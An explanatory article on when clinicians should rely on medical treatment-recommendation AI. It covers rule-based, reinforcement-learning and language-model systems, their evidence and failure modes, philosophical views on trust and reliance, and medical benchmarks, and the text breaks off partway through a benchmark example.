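# Relying on medical AI for treatment decisions: when clinicians and patients should follow its recommendations

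## What treatment recommendation systems do and how they arrive at their advice

Treatment recommendation systems are computer programs that suggest how to treat a particular patient, including which drug to give and at what dose, which test to order, and whether to operate or wait. They are a type of clinical decision support system, which is any software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Researchers were already building treatment recommendation systems in the 1970s, using rules supplied by experts. Later systems learned from hospital records, and most new ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from huge amounts of text and answers in text, as a chatbot does. Usually a clinician reads the advice before making a decision and has to judge how much weight to give it. That judgement depends a good deal on how the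 system produced the advice, because each kind of system makes different kinds of errors.

Suppose a man in intensive care has sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. His blood pressure has been falling for several hours. His doctor can raise it with intravenous fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels), or both. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional practice as aiming for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it stops helping, and adding a vasopressor if the shock persists. But one target does not suit every patient, and specialists still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. The doctor is inclined to give more fluid, but the bedside software recommends almost none for the next four hours and a moderate dose of vasopressor.

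That proposal is a recommendation because it names an action for one patient. Neither a risk score (say, a 30% chance of death) nor a diagnosis specifies what the doctor should do. Deciding that takes a separate skill, called management reasoning. Reliance means acting on the recommendation, here by starting the vasopressor. Following the advice when it is wrong for this man is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Any decision not to follow it is an override, whether or not that decision turns out to be sensible.

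Much of the research on such decisions tests doctors' choices outside real care, using written patient cases called vignettes. A randomised trial assigns participants to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the thing under test. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a randomised trial in which 92 physicians worked through five vignettes, half with GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023, and half with only their usual reference sources. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably consistent with the data; the method behind a 95% interval produces one that contains the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Other studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event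 in two groups; a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 20 of 100 patients die in one group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 die in the other, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11, and the odds ratio is 0.44.

### Why treatment is harder to check than diagnosis

A diagnosis often has one right answer, which a biopsy or a later scan may reveal, but a decision about management often doesn't. The GPT-4 trial's report gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in the upper lobe of a hospital patient's lung. Even if everyone agrees that it is quite likely to be cancer, the right next step could be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, a scheduled outpatient biopsy if the health system can be trusted to arrange one, a PET scan if the patient dreads an invasive procedure, or repeated imaging if the patient has little time to live for other reasons. Waiting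 is also a choice and carries its own risks. The correct answer depends partly on what the patient wants, so a system needs information about the patient as well as about lung nodules.

A second difficulty is that doctors never see the outcome of the treatment they withheld. If the man with sepsis survives on the vasopressor, nobody learns whether he would have survived on fluid. Randomised trials address this problem for groups, because random assignment makes the groups comparable, but they cannot do so for an individual, and nobody has run a trial for every combination of dose, hour and patient. Developers of recommendation systems have therefore needed a substitute for the missing outcomes, and the oldest is expert opinion.

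### Rules and cases that experts supply

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A doctor typed answers to a series of questions at a terminal, as *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows for a version from June 1978. The program chose its questions using a store of if-then rules. Each rule linked clinical facts, such as where the sample came from or how the bacteria looked under the microscope, to a conclusion, with a number for how strongly the facts supported it. The program worked backwards from the goal of choosing a drug. This required a list of likely organisms, so the program looked up the rules that could identify an organism and prompted the doctor for any missing facts those rules needed. The doctor could then inspect the chain of rules behind the advice.

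Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, compared MYCIN's drug choices with those of nine human prescribers in ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists judged the choices blind and rated 65% of MYCIN's acceptable. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* describes an earlier, unblinded test on blood infections. The developers found its results hard to interpret, partly because an unblinded study invites bias and partly because the specialists disagreed about the best regimen for each case. Blinding does not resolve such disagreement, so the 65% rating reflects both the program's errors and the judges' differences of opinion. It also does not measure whether the patients would have recovered.

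Rule-based systems fail mainly because they lack rules for some cases. If no rule covers an unusual organism, or the way a second illness changes the choice of drug, the program applies the rules it has and produces a regimen that looks like any other. MYCIN's developers planned to measure completeness by counting the counterexamples that forced them to add or change a rule. This measure is sensible, but it can find only the gaps that someone thinks to test. If an existing rule is faulty, however, an expert can read it and correct it.

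IBM's Watson for Oncology used machine learning to recommend treatments for 13 cancers, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). IBM told customers that the recommendations were based on data from real patients. In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal company slides that contradicted this. *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, from KFF Health News, reports that the slides recorded "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" identified by company specialists and customers. The slides attributed the problem mainly to how IBM engineers and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center had trained the software, using a small number of "synthetic" (invented) cases. The treatment for each case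 came from a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM replied that this information was out of date, and HealthExec dates the incidents to 2016.

The bad examples don't show how often the software gives bad advice, and the public knows about the slides describing them only through journalists. Still, it is plausible that training on invented cases would cause such errors. An invented case contains only the complications its author thought of, and its "correct" answer is that author's preference. Software that learns from a handful of these cases will reproduce the habits of a few doctors at one hospital, and it will have little basis for advising a patient with a combination of complications that none of them imagined.

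### Learning doses from hospital records

Some systems instead learn from what happened to real patients. This can be fairly simple when treatment comes down to a single choice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* (Angehrn, Haldna et al., 2020) describes software from the Dutch company Pacmed for treating urinary tract infections. The software learned from the records of more than 200,000 patients, including which antibiotic each patient received and whether it worked. For a new patient, it estimates each drug's chance of clearing the infection.

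Sepsis is harder because the doctor adjusts the doses every few hours, and each adjustment affects what the patient needs next. For such problems, researchers use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that maximise a long-run reward. The best-known example in medicine is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

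The researchers first divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour blocks. Each block held 48 measurements, including vital signs, laboratory results, age, existing illnesses and treatments so far. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar condition. The system treats each group as one patient state and does not distinguish between patients in the same state.

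The possible actions are the 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses. The lowest level of each is zero, and the other four divide the doses that doctors had given into quarters. The advice for the man with falling pressure might be 1 to 50 millilitres of fluid over four hours and 0.08 to 0.22 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

Every square in every state then gets a value. For the best possible strategy, the value obeys this equation:

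Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′, s, a) · [ R(s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the patient's present state, a is the pair of doses under consideration, and Q(s, a) is the value of giving those doses in that state. The symbol s′ is a possible state four hours later, and T(s′, s, a) is the probability of reaching it, which the developers estimated by counting how often that had happened in the records. R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, which is +100 if the patient's course ends in survival, −100 if it ends in death, and zero at every earlier step. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best doses a′ available in the next state, so Q(s, a) also depends on all later decisions. The discount factor γ, which the developers set at 0.99, makes distant rewards count slightly less than near ones. The sign Σ sums over the possible next states.

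Suppose one pair of doses, given in a certain state, led directly to survival in 80% of past cases and to death in 20%. Its value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. A pair with a 70% survival rate would be worth 40, so the system recommends the first pair. A pair of doses given four hours earlier that always led to this state would be worth 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. The algorithm repeats these calculations for every state until the ranking of doses stops changing.

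Because the developers could not simply try the AI Clinician on patients, they estimated how well it would perform from records of care that other doctors had given, a procedure known as off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives most weight to the outcomes of past patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have done. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate in the test hospitals was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The software would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

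### How records mislead

The weak point is the probability T, which measures what happened to patients after a dose, not what the dose caused. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who die most often, so in the raw records high doses appear to cause deaths. This is called confounding, where a third factor, in this case severity of illness, affects both the treatment and the outcome. An algorithm can correct for severity only as far as the 48 measurements capture it. For example, a doctor may have acted on seeing that a patient was grey and confused, signs that were never entered in the database.

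*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequences in a sepsis model similar in design to the AI Clinician, three of whose developers were co-authors. The algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Hardly any had gone untreated, so the data contained almost no evidence against withholding treatment, and the algorithm rated that option higher. When the team let the algorithm control only intubation, it recommended intubating far more often than doctors did, because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend.

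Grouping patients into states also makes the recommendations somewhat arbitrary. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting treatment choices matched those of the first run only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, they matched 14% of the time. These models were deliberately crude, but a doctor who sees one recommendation cannot tell that another run on the same data would have produced a different one.

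The AI Clinician's developers guarded against untried doses by excluding transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the training records. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. The safeguard rules out the wildest advice, but in the other 237 states, almost a third of the total, at most 5% of doctors had done what the software recommends.

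Evaluation on past records often cannot expose bad strategies. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, on average only 25 had received treatment that matched the learned strategy throughout. Their stays were also unusually short, at under four time blocks compared with the usual 13. One standard estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, since the only patients who matched it were those well enough to need neither drug. The AI Clinician's developers softened their policy so that every record carried some weight, and they reply that its advice is very different from giving no drugs. But they concede that one can infer little about which was right when the software and the doctors differ, which is when a recommendation would change what a doctor does.

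The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the advice is weaker evidence for the advice than it appears. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended dose and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Large gaps occur mostly in patients on very large doses, who are the sickest.

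Later work has done more to refine the algorithms than to remove this problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, built a successor that relies on doctors' past choices for milder cases. They estimate a survival rate of 97.81% under its advice, against 83.26% under the doctors' own. That would cut deaths from about 17 in 100 to about 2 by changing only two kinds of dose. The AI Clinician's developers noted that new treatments for the same disease had failed for more than a decade, so confounding is a more likely explanation than a discovery of that size. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, also note that survivors received some bad decisions and patients who died received some good ones, so an outcome weeks later is weak evidence about any single dose.

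Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained reinforcement learning systems on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose drugs that prevent clots. With a conventional reward based on disability after three months, plus a penalty for early deterioration, the learned strategy outperformed the doctors by a small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.0002). But a model using only pre-treatment information could predict 70% of the variation in that disability score, so the reward largely measured how ill patients were on arrival. Once Rhee subtracted the predictable part, three quarters of the gain disappeared and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study covers one registry and one treatment decision, but the same reasoning applies wherever the reward is a raw outcome. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning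 for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) likewise finds that the usual scores can favour a system for closely copying doctors' habits, including those with no therapeutic purpose, and judges clinical use still "far from reality".

### Testing the AI Clinician for dangerous advice

Researchers can use past records to check how often a system proposes something that experts consider plainly dangerous, even if those records cannot settle which strategy is best. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), whose team included three of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four such hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment, and searched 984,269 decision points for them.

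| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, a sign of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
| Normal blood pressure, with signs of fluid overload | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

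The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than doctors in three of the four situations. The difference was not statistically significant in the rarest situation, shown in the third row of the table. In total, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the software recommended 20,079, about 6% fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for each hazard, and its total fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total.

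The result counts modestly in the system's favour, but it does not show that patients would have done better, because the study did not assess outcomes. Some of the "hazards" were also not mistakes. Doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage, and the data probably still included some dying patients whose low pressure the staff had rightly left alone, despite efforts to exclude them. The software can learn the wrong lesson from these patients, since nothing in the records marks the decision as a special case. Perhaps more importantly, the system still made almost 19,000 hazardous recommendations despite a penalty designed specifically to discourage them. Festor and colleagues defined only four hazards, and they mention others that a finished product would have to cover, such as rapid infusions of fluid for patients with heart failure. In 2019 the AI Clinician's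 developers described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and researchers have since presented its advice to doctors in a simulated intensive care ward.

### Language models

An LLM system works from text, such as the doctor's question, visit notes, laboratory results and a list of medicines, rather than from a grid of doses or a table of values. Many systems then search a library of guidelines for passages that resemble the case and add the best matches to the input. The model writes its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the input and the answer so far. The output may be a paragraph of advice. In another design, the software reads the doctor's notes in the background and shows a green signal if it detects no problem with the plan, or a yellow or red one if it does.

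LLMs are far more flexible than earlier systems. MYCIN covered infections and the AI Clinician covered two treatments for one disease, whereas an LLM will answer questions about a lung nodule, an antibiotic or a vasopressor, and can take the patient's wishes into account if someone enters them. But an LLM's probabilities are for words. The AI Clinician's values at least estimate survival, even if confounding distorts them, while an LLM can recommend a drug fluently without any such estimate, so its fluency is not evidence that the drug will help.

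Errors can enter at each step. The most common cause is probably missing context. If a note describes a nodule but leaves out the patient's short life expectancy, the system will tend to recommend a biopsy, which is the standard advice for patients expected to live longer. The search may return an outdated guideline, or one for adults when the patient is a child. When writing its advice, the model may invent facts, such as a dose or a study, and state them in the same confident tone as the rest. Including guideline passages in the input makes this less likely, but the model can still misread them or add claims they don't support.

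Omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still fail to mention that the drug requires a kidney test first. Omissions are even harder to spot with a coloured signal, because green looks the same whether the software checked for the relevant danger and found nothing or never checked for it.

Tests of these systems do not always count such errors. In the GPT-4 trial, as in many medical examinations, graders gave credit for potentially correct answers and did not deduct points for wrong ones. An answer with three good suggestions and one invented dose would have scored the same as one with only the three good suggestions. The investigators separately assessed possible harm and found little or no difference between the groups. They also warn that in real use the physician may be the only reliable safeguard against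 misinformation, which adds to the physician's mental work.

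## What justifies relying on a recommendation one cannot fully check

A doctor can usually check only part of a system's advice, and she cannot catch mistakes in the rest. The doctor treating the man with sepsis can confirm that the software has his blood pressure right. She cannot recompute the values of 25 dose combinations from thousands of other admissions, and even if she could, she would not learn what either treatment would do to him. Doctors already routinely act on laboratory results they did not produce and on advice from specialists whose reasoning they could not reconstruct. Philosophers have long asked when such dependence is reasonable, and several have recently asked the same about medical software.

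### Trust and reliance

Much of that work starts from a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986. Relying on people means counting on them to behave in a certain way, whatever their reasons. Trusting them, in Baier's view, means relying on their goodwill and not only on "their dependable habits". *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) gives the example of a burglar who relies on a homeowner to go out at nine next Monday because he has noticed that she does so every week. It would be odd to say that he trusts her to. A man in chronic pain who returns to his doctor of 15 years is also relying on someone, but he expects the doctor to want to help him. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* adds that we are betrayed when a colleague gives way, but not when a bridge does.

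Hatherley argues from this that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it:

1. Trust takes more than a confident prediction. Some philosophers hold that we can trust only someone with the right motives, such as goodwill. Others hold that trusting people includes judging that they ought to do something, so that we can blame them if they don't.
2. Software has no motives, and it makes no sense to blame it for a patient's death. People look instead to the designers, the doctor or the hospital.
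3. Software can therefore be reliable, but it cannot be trustworthy.

This would matter most if software came to outperform doctors. Hatherley thinks doctors would then have a duty to align their judgements with the software's, and that patients would depend on something they cannot trust for decisions they used to leave to a doctor. Patients who trust their doctor are more willing to reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment, so losing that trust could affect their care.

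The replies dispute different steps of the argument. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, reject the first step. They define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, so the thing trusted needs no human qualities. A doctor trusts dosing software in this sense if she has compared its doses with her own for several months, found them sound and stopped checking. Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, objects that the simplest version of this account involves no expectations of anyone else. On that version, if the doctor stops checking and a patient is harmed, she can blame only herself, even if the manufacturer encouraged her to depend on its product.

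Nickel argues instead that trusting a system means giving it discretionary authority. The doctor lets the system answer a question she would otherwise have settled herself, because she expects it to answer well and thinks it ought to. The "ought" comes from what the product is for, much as a thermometer ought to show the right temperature. The software cannot owe her a good answer, but Nickel holds that the people who design and deploy it take on that obligation when they invite her trust. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that an international panel of experts agreed on a similar definition. A follower of Hatherley could answer that this is really trust in people, by way of the software. Nickel leaves that possibility open, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

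In *Intentional machines* (2022), Starke and colleagues dispute the second step. They argue that developers' intentions are present in the systems they build, so one can ask about a system's intentions as well as its reliability and competence. This is plausible for some purposes. A dosing program designed to increase sales of a drug deserves less confidence than one designed to keep patients alive, even if the two have made the same recommendations so far. But those intentions are fixed when the developers finish their work, and a dosing program is not moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, as the trusted person is on an influential account of trust by the philosopher Karen Jones.

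Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, questions why it should matter whether medical software is trustworthy, since people mostly want it to be accurate and consistent. Mainz compares complaining that it is untrustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner. Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations by itself. If a dying patient trusts his doctor to hide from his wife that a blood transfusion could have saved him, that trust alone does not oblige the doctor to keep quiet.

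Mainz seems right about the doctor's immediate decision. Whether she should start the vasopressor depends on how likely the advice is to be good for this man, and calling her attitude trust or reliance does not change that probability. But the dispute also raises the question of who must answer for wrong advice, which accuracy does not settle. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) accordingly warns that campaigns to build public trust can leave people exposed and divert attention from what would justify that trust. One can accept that conclusion without settling what trust is.

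### Explanations and track records

A clinician or patient might be justified in relying on a particular recommendation because the system can explain how it reached it, or because similar recommendations have a record of turning out well. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on the record in 2019, by comparing AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients do better with these drugs justifies prescribing them. Theories about mechanisms, on the other hand, have often led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that insisting on explainable software could mean choosing a less accurate system to gain a kind of understanding that medicine often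 does without.

The comparison is good, but it sets a high standard. Doctors gave lithium to patients and observed what happened, whereas the case for the AI Clinician rests on estimates from the records of patients it never advised. A drug is the same substance for everyone, while a recommendation system proposes different treatments for different people. A successful trial of such a system would therefore show that following it helps on average, but not which of its recommendations helped.

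Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the same idea into a theory called computational reliabilism. A doctor may justifiably believe a system's output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses by a method nobody can follow. Its next dose is more likely to be right if a reliable process produced its earlier successes than if luck did, so the task is to rule out luck. They propose four kinds of evidence:

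- tests of the program against known solutions and against experimental data
- robustness analysis, which shows whether the results reflect real features of the problem or accidents of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts in the field

These criteria rule out some systems. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis model fails on robustness because its advice changed with the random starting point, and a person can see that without understanding the algorithm.

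Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations alone cannot justify relying on a recommendation. The usual way to explain an opaque program is to build a second program that approximates it and displays the result as, say, a heat map or a decision tree. But the second program can also mislead, for instance by leaving out an important variable, so the doctor needs a reason to trust it too.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument in 2021 against using such explanations to check single decisions. An explanation produced after the fact shows at best which inputs influenced an output, not whether they should have. Their main examples come from diagnosis. A heat map may highlight the correct part of a lung on an X-ray without showing what in that area the program responded to, and readers tend to assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked for. The explanation is also an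 approximation with its own errors, so it cannot confirm that the program was right about a particular patient. They recommend relying on thorough testing across many patients and using explanations mainly to help developers and auditors find faults in a system.

The same argument applies to treatment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of explanation for recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor, written for a simulated intensive care ward. The first compared the value of the recommended dose with those of the alternatives, the second gave the predicted change in short-term mortality, the third listed the five most important inputs, and the fourth showed the three past cases that had most influenced the advice. An explanation of the first kind might show a doctor that vasopressor scores much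 higher than fluid for her patient. If confounding has distorted the scores, it has distorted the explanation too, and a large gap between the scores will make a bad recommendation look more certain.

The past cases are more useful because the doctor may notice that all three patients were decades younger than hers or had a different kind of infection. That would give her a reason to doubt the advice, although finding three similar patients would not prove it right. Systems simple enough to read are an exception. MYCIN's chain of rules, for example, was the program's actual route to its advice, but reasoning that a doctor can read can still be wrong.

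Ferrario and Loi doubt that an explanation gives a doctor better grounds for trusting the software, but think it might give patients better grounds for trusting the doctor and the software as a pair. The pair would be more reliable than either alone if explanations helped doctors notice errors, but experiments so far give mixed results on whether they do. Because this arrangement depends on doctors continuing to check the software, Ferrario and Loi point out that the public should trust medical AI only if its users do not trust it completely.

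The literature remains divided. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles. Some considered a full understanding of the system unnecessary if someone could validate its results, while others warned against turning doctors into technicians who follow orders. On balance, the case for relying on a system's track record is stronger, because evidence about outcomes bears directly on whether the advice is good. But that case assumes the record covers patients similar to the one being treated.

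### What a track record leaves out

A program's reliability is always relative to some range of cases. Suppose a dosing program chooses well for 96% of ordinary patients but only 60% of those with advanced liver disease, and that 50 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. It will choose well for 912 of the 950 ordinary patients and 30 of the other 50, or 942 in all. An advertised success rate of 94% would be accurate, but it would badly mislead a doctor treating a patient with advanced liver disease.

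Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies in this way, and note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, observe that people who are missing from the training data "simply do not exist for the AI". They sensibly argue that a doctor has no right to ignore a system that demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients, since her freedom to decide exists for the patient's benefit. But she may, and sometimes must, reject a particular recommendation if she has arguments that it is not the best one for this patient.

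A good result for one patient does not justify relying on a system's recommendations. Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, imagine a poor system whose advice happens to match the guidelines for one person with cancer. The patient does well, but anyone who relied on the system for that reason would be in danger the next time. They also consider a patient who does well by relying on a good system merely because it is convenient, a habit that would also lead to relying on a bad one. Because few patients can assess the evidence themselves, Starke and Ienca allow them to use a substitute, such as regulatory approval based on suitable randomised trials.

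Another objection is that doctors owe their patients reasons. If a man with sepsis, or his wife, asks why he is getting a vasopressor instead of more fluid, "the computer said so" is a poor answer. Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor has to explain the treatment, not the algorithm. She can say what the drug does, what its side effects are and what the alternative would involve. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't explain why he is getting one treatment rather than the other. If the doctor were relying on a drug of unknown mechanism, she could at least say that patients in a trial did better on it than on the alternative. She can't say this about the advice of an untested system, so the objection is strongest against systems with the least evidence behind them.

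Durán and Jongsma insist that knowing a system is reliable is not enough to decide what to do. They describe a program that predicts which premature babies will develop a serious infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never fall ill. Both groups could accept the prediction. A recommendation system also picks an action, and which action it picks depends on somebody's view of what counts as a good result. The AI Clinician was optimized only for survival. A patient who would refuse months on a ventilator has a different goal, and even a perfect record on survival would be little evidence that the system's recommendations serve that goal.

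### Replacing the doctor's reasons or adding to them

Suppose the system has a good record on patients like this one, and the doctor still favours fluid. Philosophers who study expertise disagree about what she should do with her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's view should replace one's own reasons on the question. If I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself, mixing in my own reasoning will on the whole make me less accurate. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set all her own reasons aside has no way to recognise an outrageous error. In Lackey's view, an expert is an adviser, whose opinion is strong evidence to weigh together with everything else. Both philosophers were writing about people, but a doctor using medical AI faces the same choice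 between their views.

Suppose one of two treatments is better for each patient, and the software picks it for 90 patients in 100 while the doctor picks it for 80. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 26 of the 100 patients, and the software will be right for about 18 of those and the doctor for about 8.

On Zagzebski's view, the doctor follows the software for all 26. On Lackey's view, she combines its advice with her own evidence. If she is 80% sure that fluid is better, her own odds are 4 to 1 for fluid. The software is right nine times out of ten, so its advice counts 9 to 1 for the vasopressor. Together these give odds of 9 to 4 for the vasopressor, or about 69%, so she should still follow the software. She should go against it only if she is more than 90% sure of her own choice and has good grounds for that confidence. The two views therefore recommend the same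 action for most patients, provided the software really is that much better than the doctor.

They differ more in what they tell the doctor to consider. Raz's original account helps here because it says an authority's decision replaces only the reasons the authority was supposed to take into account. The software has already used the man's blood pressure and laboratory results, so a doctor who treats them as a separate argument for fluid is counting them twice. It has not used the fact that he looks grey and confused, or that he told a nurse last week that he never wanted intensive care, so those reasons should keep their full weight. This seems a better rule than pure replacement or simple addition, though it requires the doctor to know what information the system used.

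### The mysterious oracle

The hardest cases are those in which the advice looks wrong. Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which a system's recommendations improve outcomes on average but are sometimes poor, and the system gives the doctor no context for telling which is which. A system can improve on doctors' choices only by recommending something they would not have done, so its most valuable advice will surprise them, as will its most dangerous. In the example above, the software's whole advantage of ten patients comes from the 26 disagreements, and so does all the harm that following it would add.

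Festor and colleagues conclude that doctors must think critically to separate new and better ideas from harmful ones. This is hard to do. If the doctor always follows the software, 90 patients in 100 get the better treatment. Each correct override adds one patient to that total, and each mistaken one removes one. If she overrides 6 of the 8 bad recommendations and 4 of the 18 good ones, the total rises to 92, but if she overrides the same 6 bad ones and 9 good ones, it falls to 87. If all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true in medicine, overriding helps only when more than half of her overrides are correct.

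Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, report a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. They do not count following everything an accurate system suggests as appropriate reliance, even when the results are good. But in this example, a doctor who cannot tell the difference would do better to follow all the advice than to override it whenever it surprised her.

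A doctor's surprise at a recommendation is still evidence against it, but how strong depends on what the advice conflicts with. If the software recommends a drug to which the patient has a known severe allergy, the doctor has strong independent evidence that the advice is wrong. If it recommends less fluid than she would give in sepsis, her surprise is weak evidence, because specialists disagree about the right balance. The designers of the intensive care simulation defined unsafe advice as extreme doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and had independent specialists confirm the scenarios. This was probably the best standard available, but they acknowledge that an unusual dose could be desirable for some patients, so a real improvement would have counted as unsafe if it looked strange enough.

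### Conditions for justified reliance

A doctor therefore needs grounds for following or rejecting advice that do not depend on how familiar it looks. The arguments above support four conditions, none of which requires her to understand the algorithm:

1. The system is competent on this kind of case. There is evidence, preferably from real care, that patients like this one do better when doctors follow it, judged by an outcome that the patient also wants.
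2. Its limits are known. The developers have established which patients, illnesses and doses the evidence does not cover, and which relevant facts the system never receives.
3. The system gives a signal when a case lies outside those limits. A warning in a manual is little use at the bedside. For the man with sepsis, the screen could show that hardly any doctors had chosen the recommended doses for patients in his condition.
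4. Someone is answerable. An identifiable person or organisation has undertaken to keep the system working as promised, to correct it when it fails and to answer to the people it harms.

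## Checking the evidence for a system before using it

Many published studies test whether medical AI systems are competent, but few of their results come from patients. The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers can put to any model and score in the same way. Vignette studies compare a model with doctors on written cases. Other studies compare a system's advice with what doctors decided in real visits. Only a trial in ordinary care can show whether patients do better when their clinicians have the system, but such trials are slow and expensive, so very few exist.

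### Benchmarks

The standard medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, and LLMs now score so highly on them that the results are little help in choosing a model. These benchmarks also don't measure how often a model's advice could hurt someone. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built for that purpose. It consists of 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists about real patients, ten for each of ten specialties, with details altered to protect the patients' identities.

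The team listed possible actions for each case, 4,249 in total, such as ordering a certain blood test or starting a certain drug. Three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9. An average doctor should take any action rated 7 or more, so a model that leaves it out makes an error of omission. An action rated 3 or less is inappropriate, so a model that recommends it makes an error of commission. Errors are more serious the closer the rating is to either end of the scale, and the team counts an error as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was. A separate LLM matches each model's answer to the list. Its matches agreed with those made by doctors about as closely as the doctors' matches agreed with each other.

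In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction, with blue skin and unstable blood pressure, five days after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, advised cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and proposed a slower infusion with drugs to dampen the reaction. The team presents this as the weaker answer.

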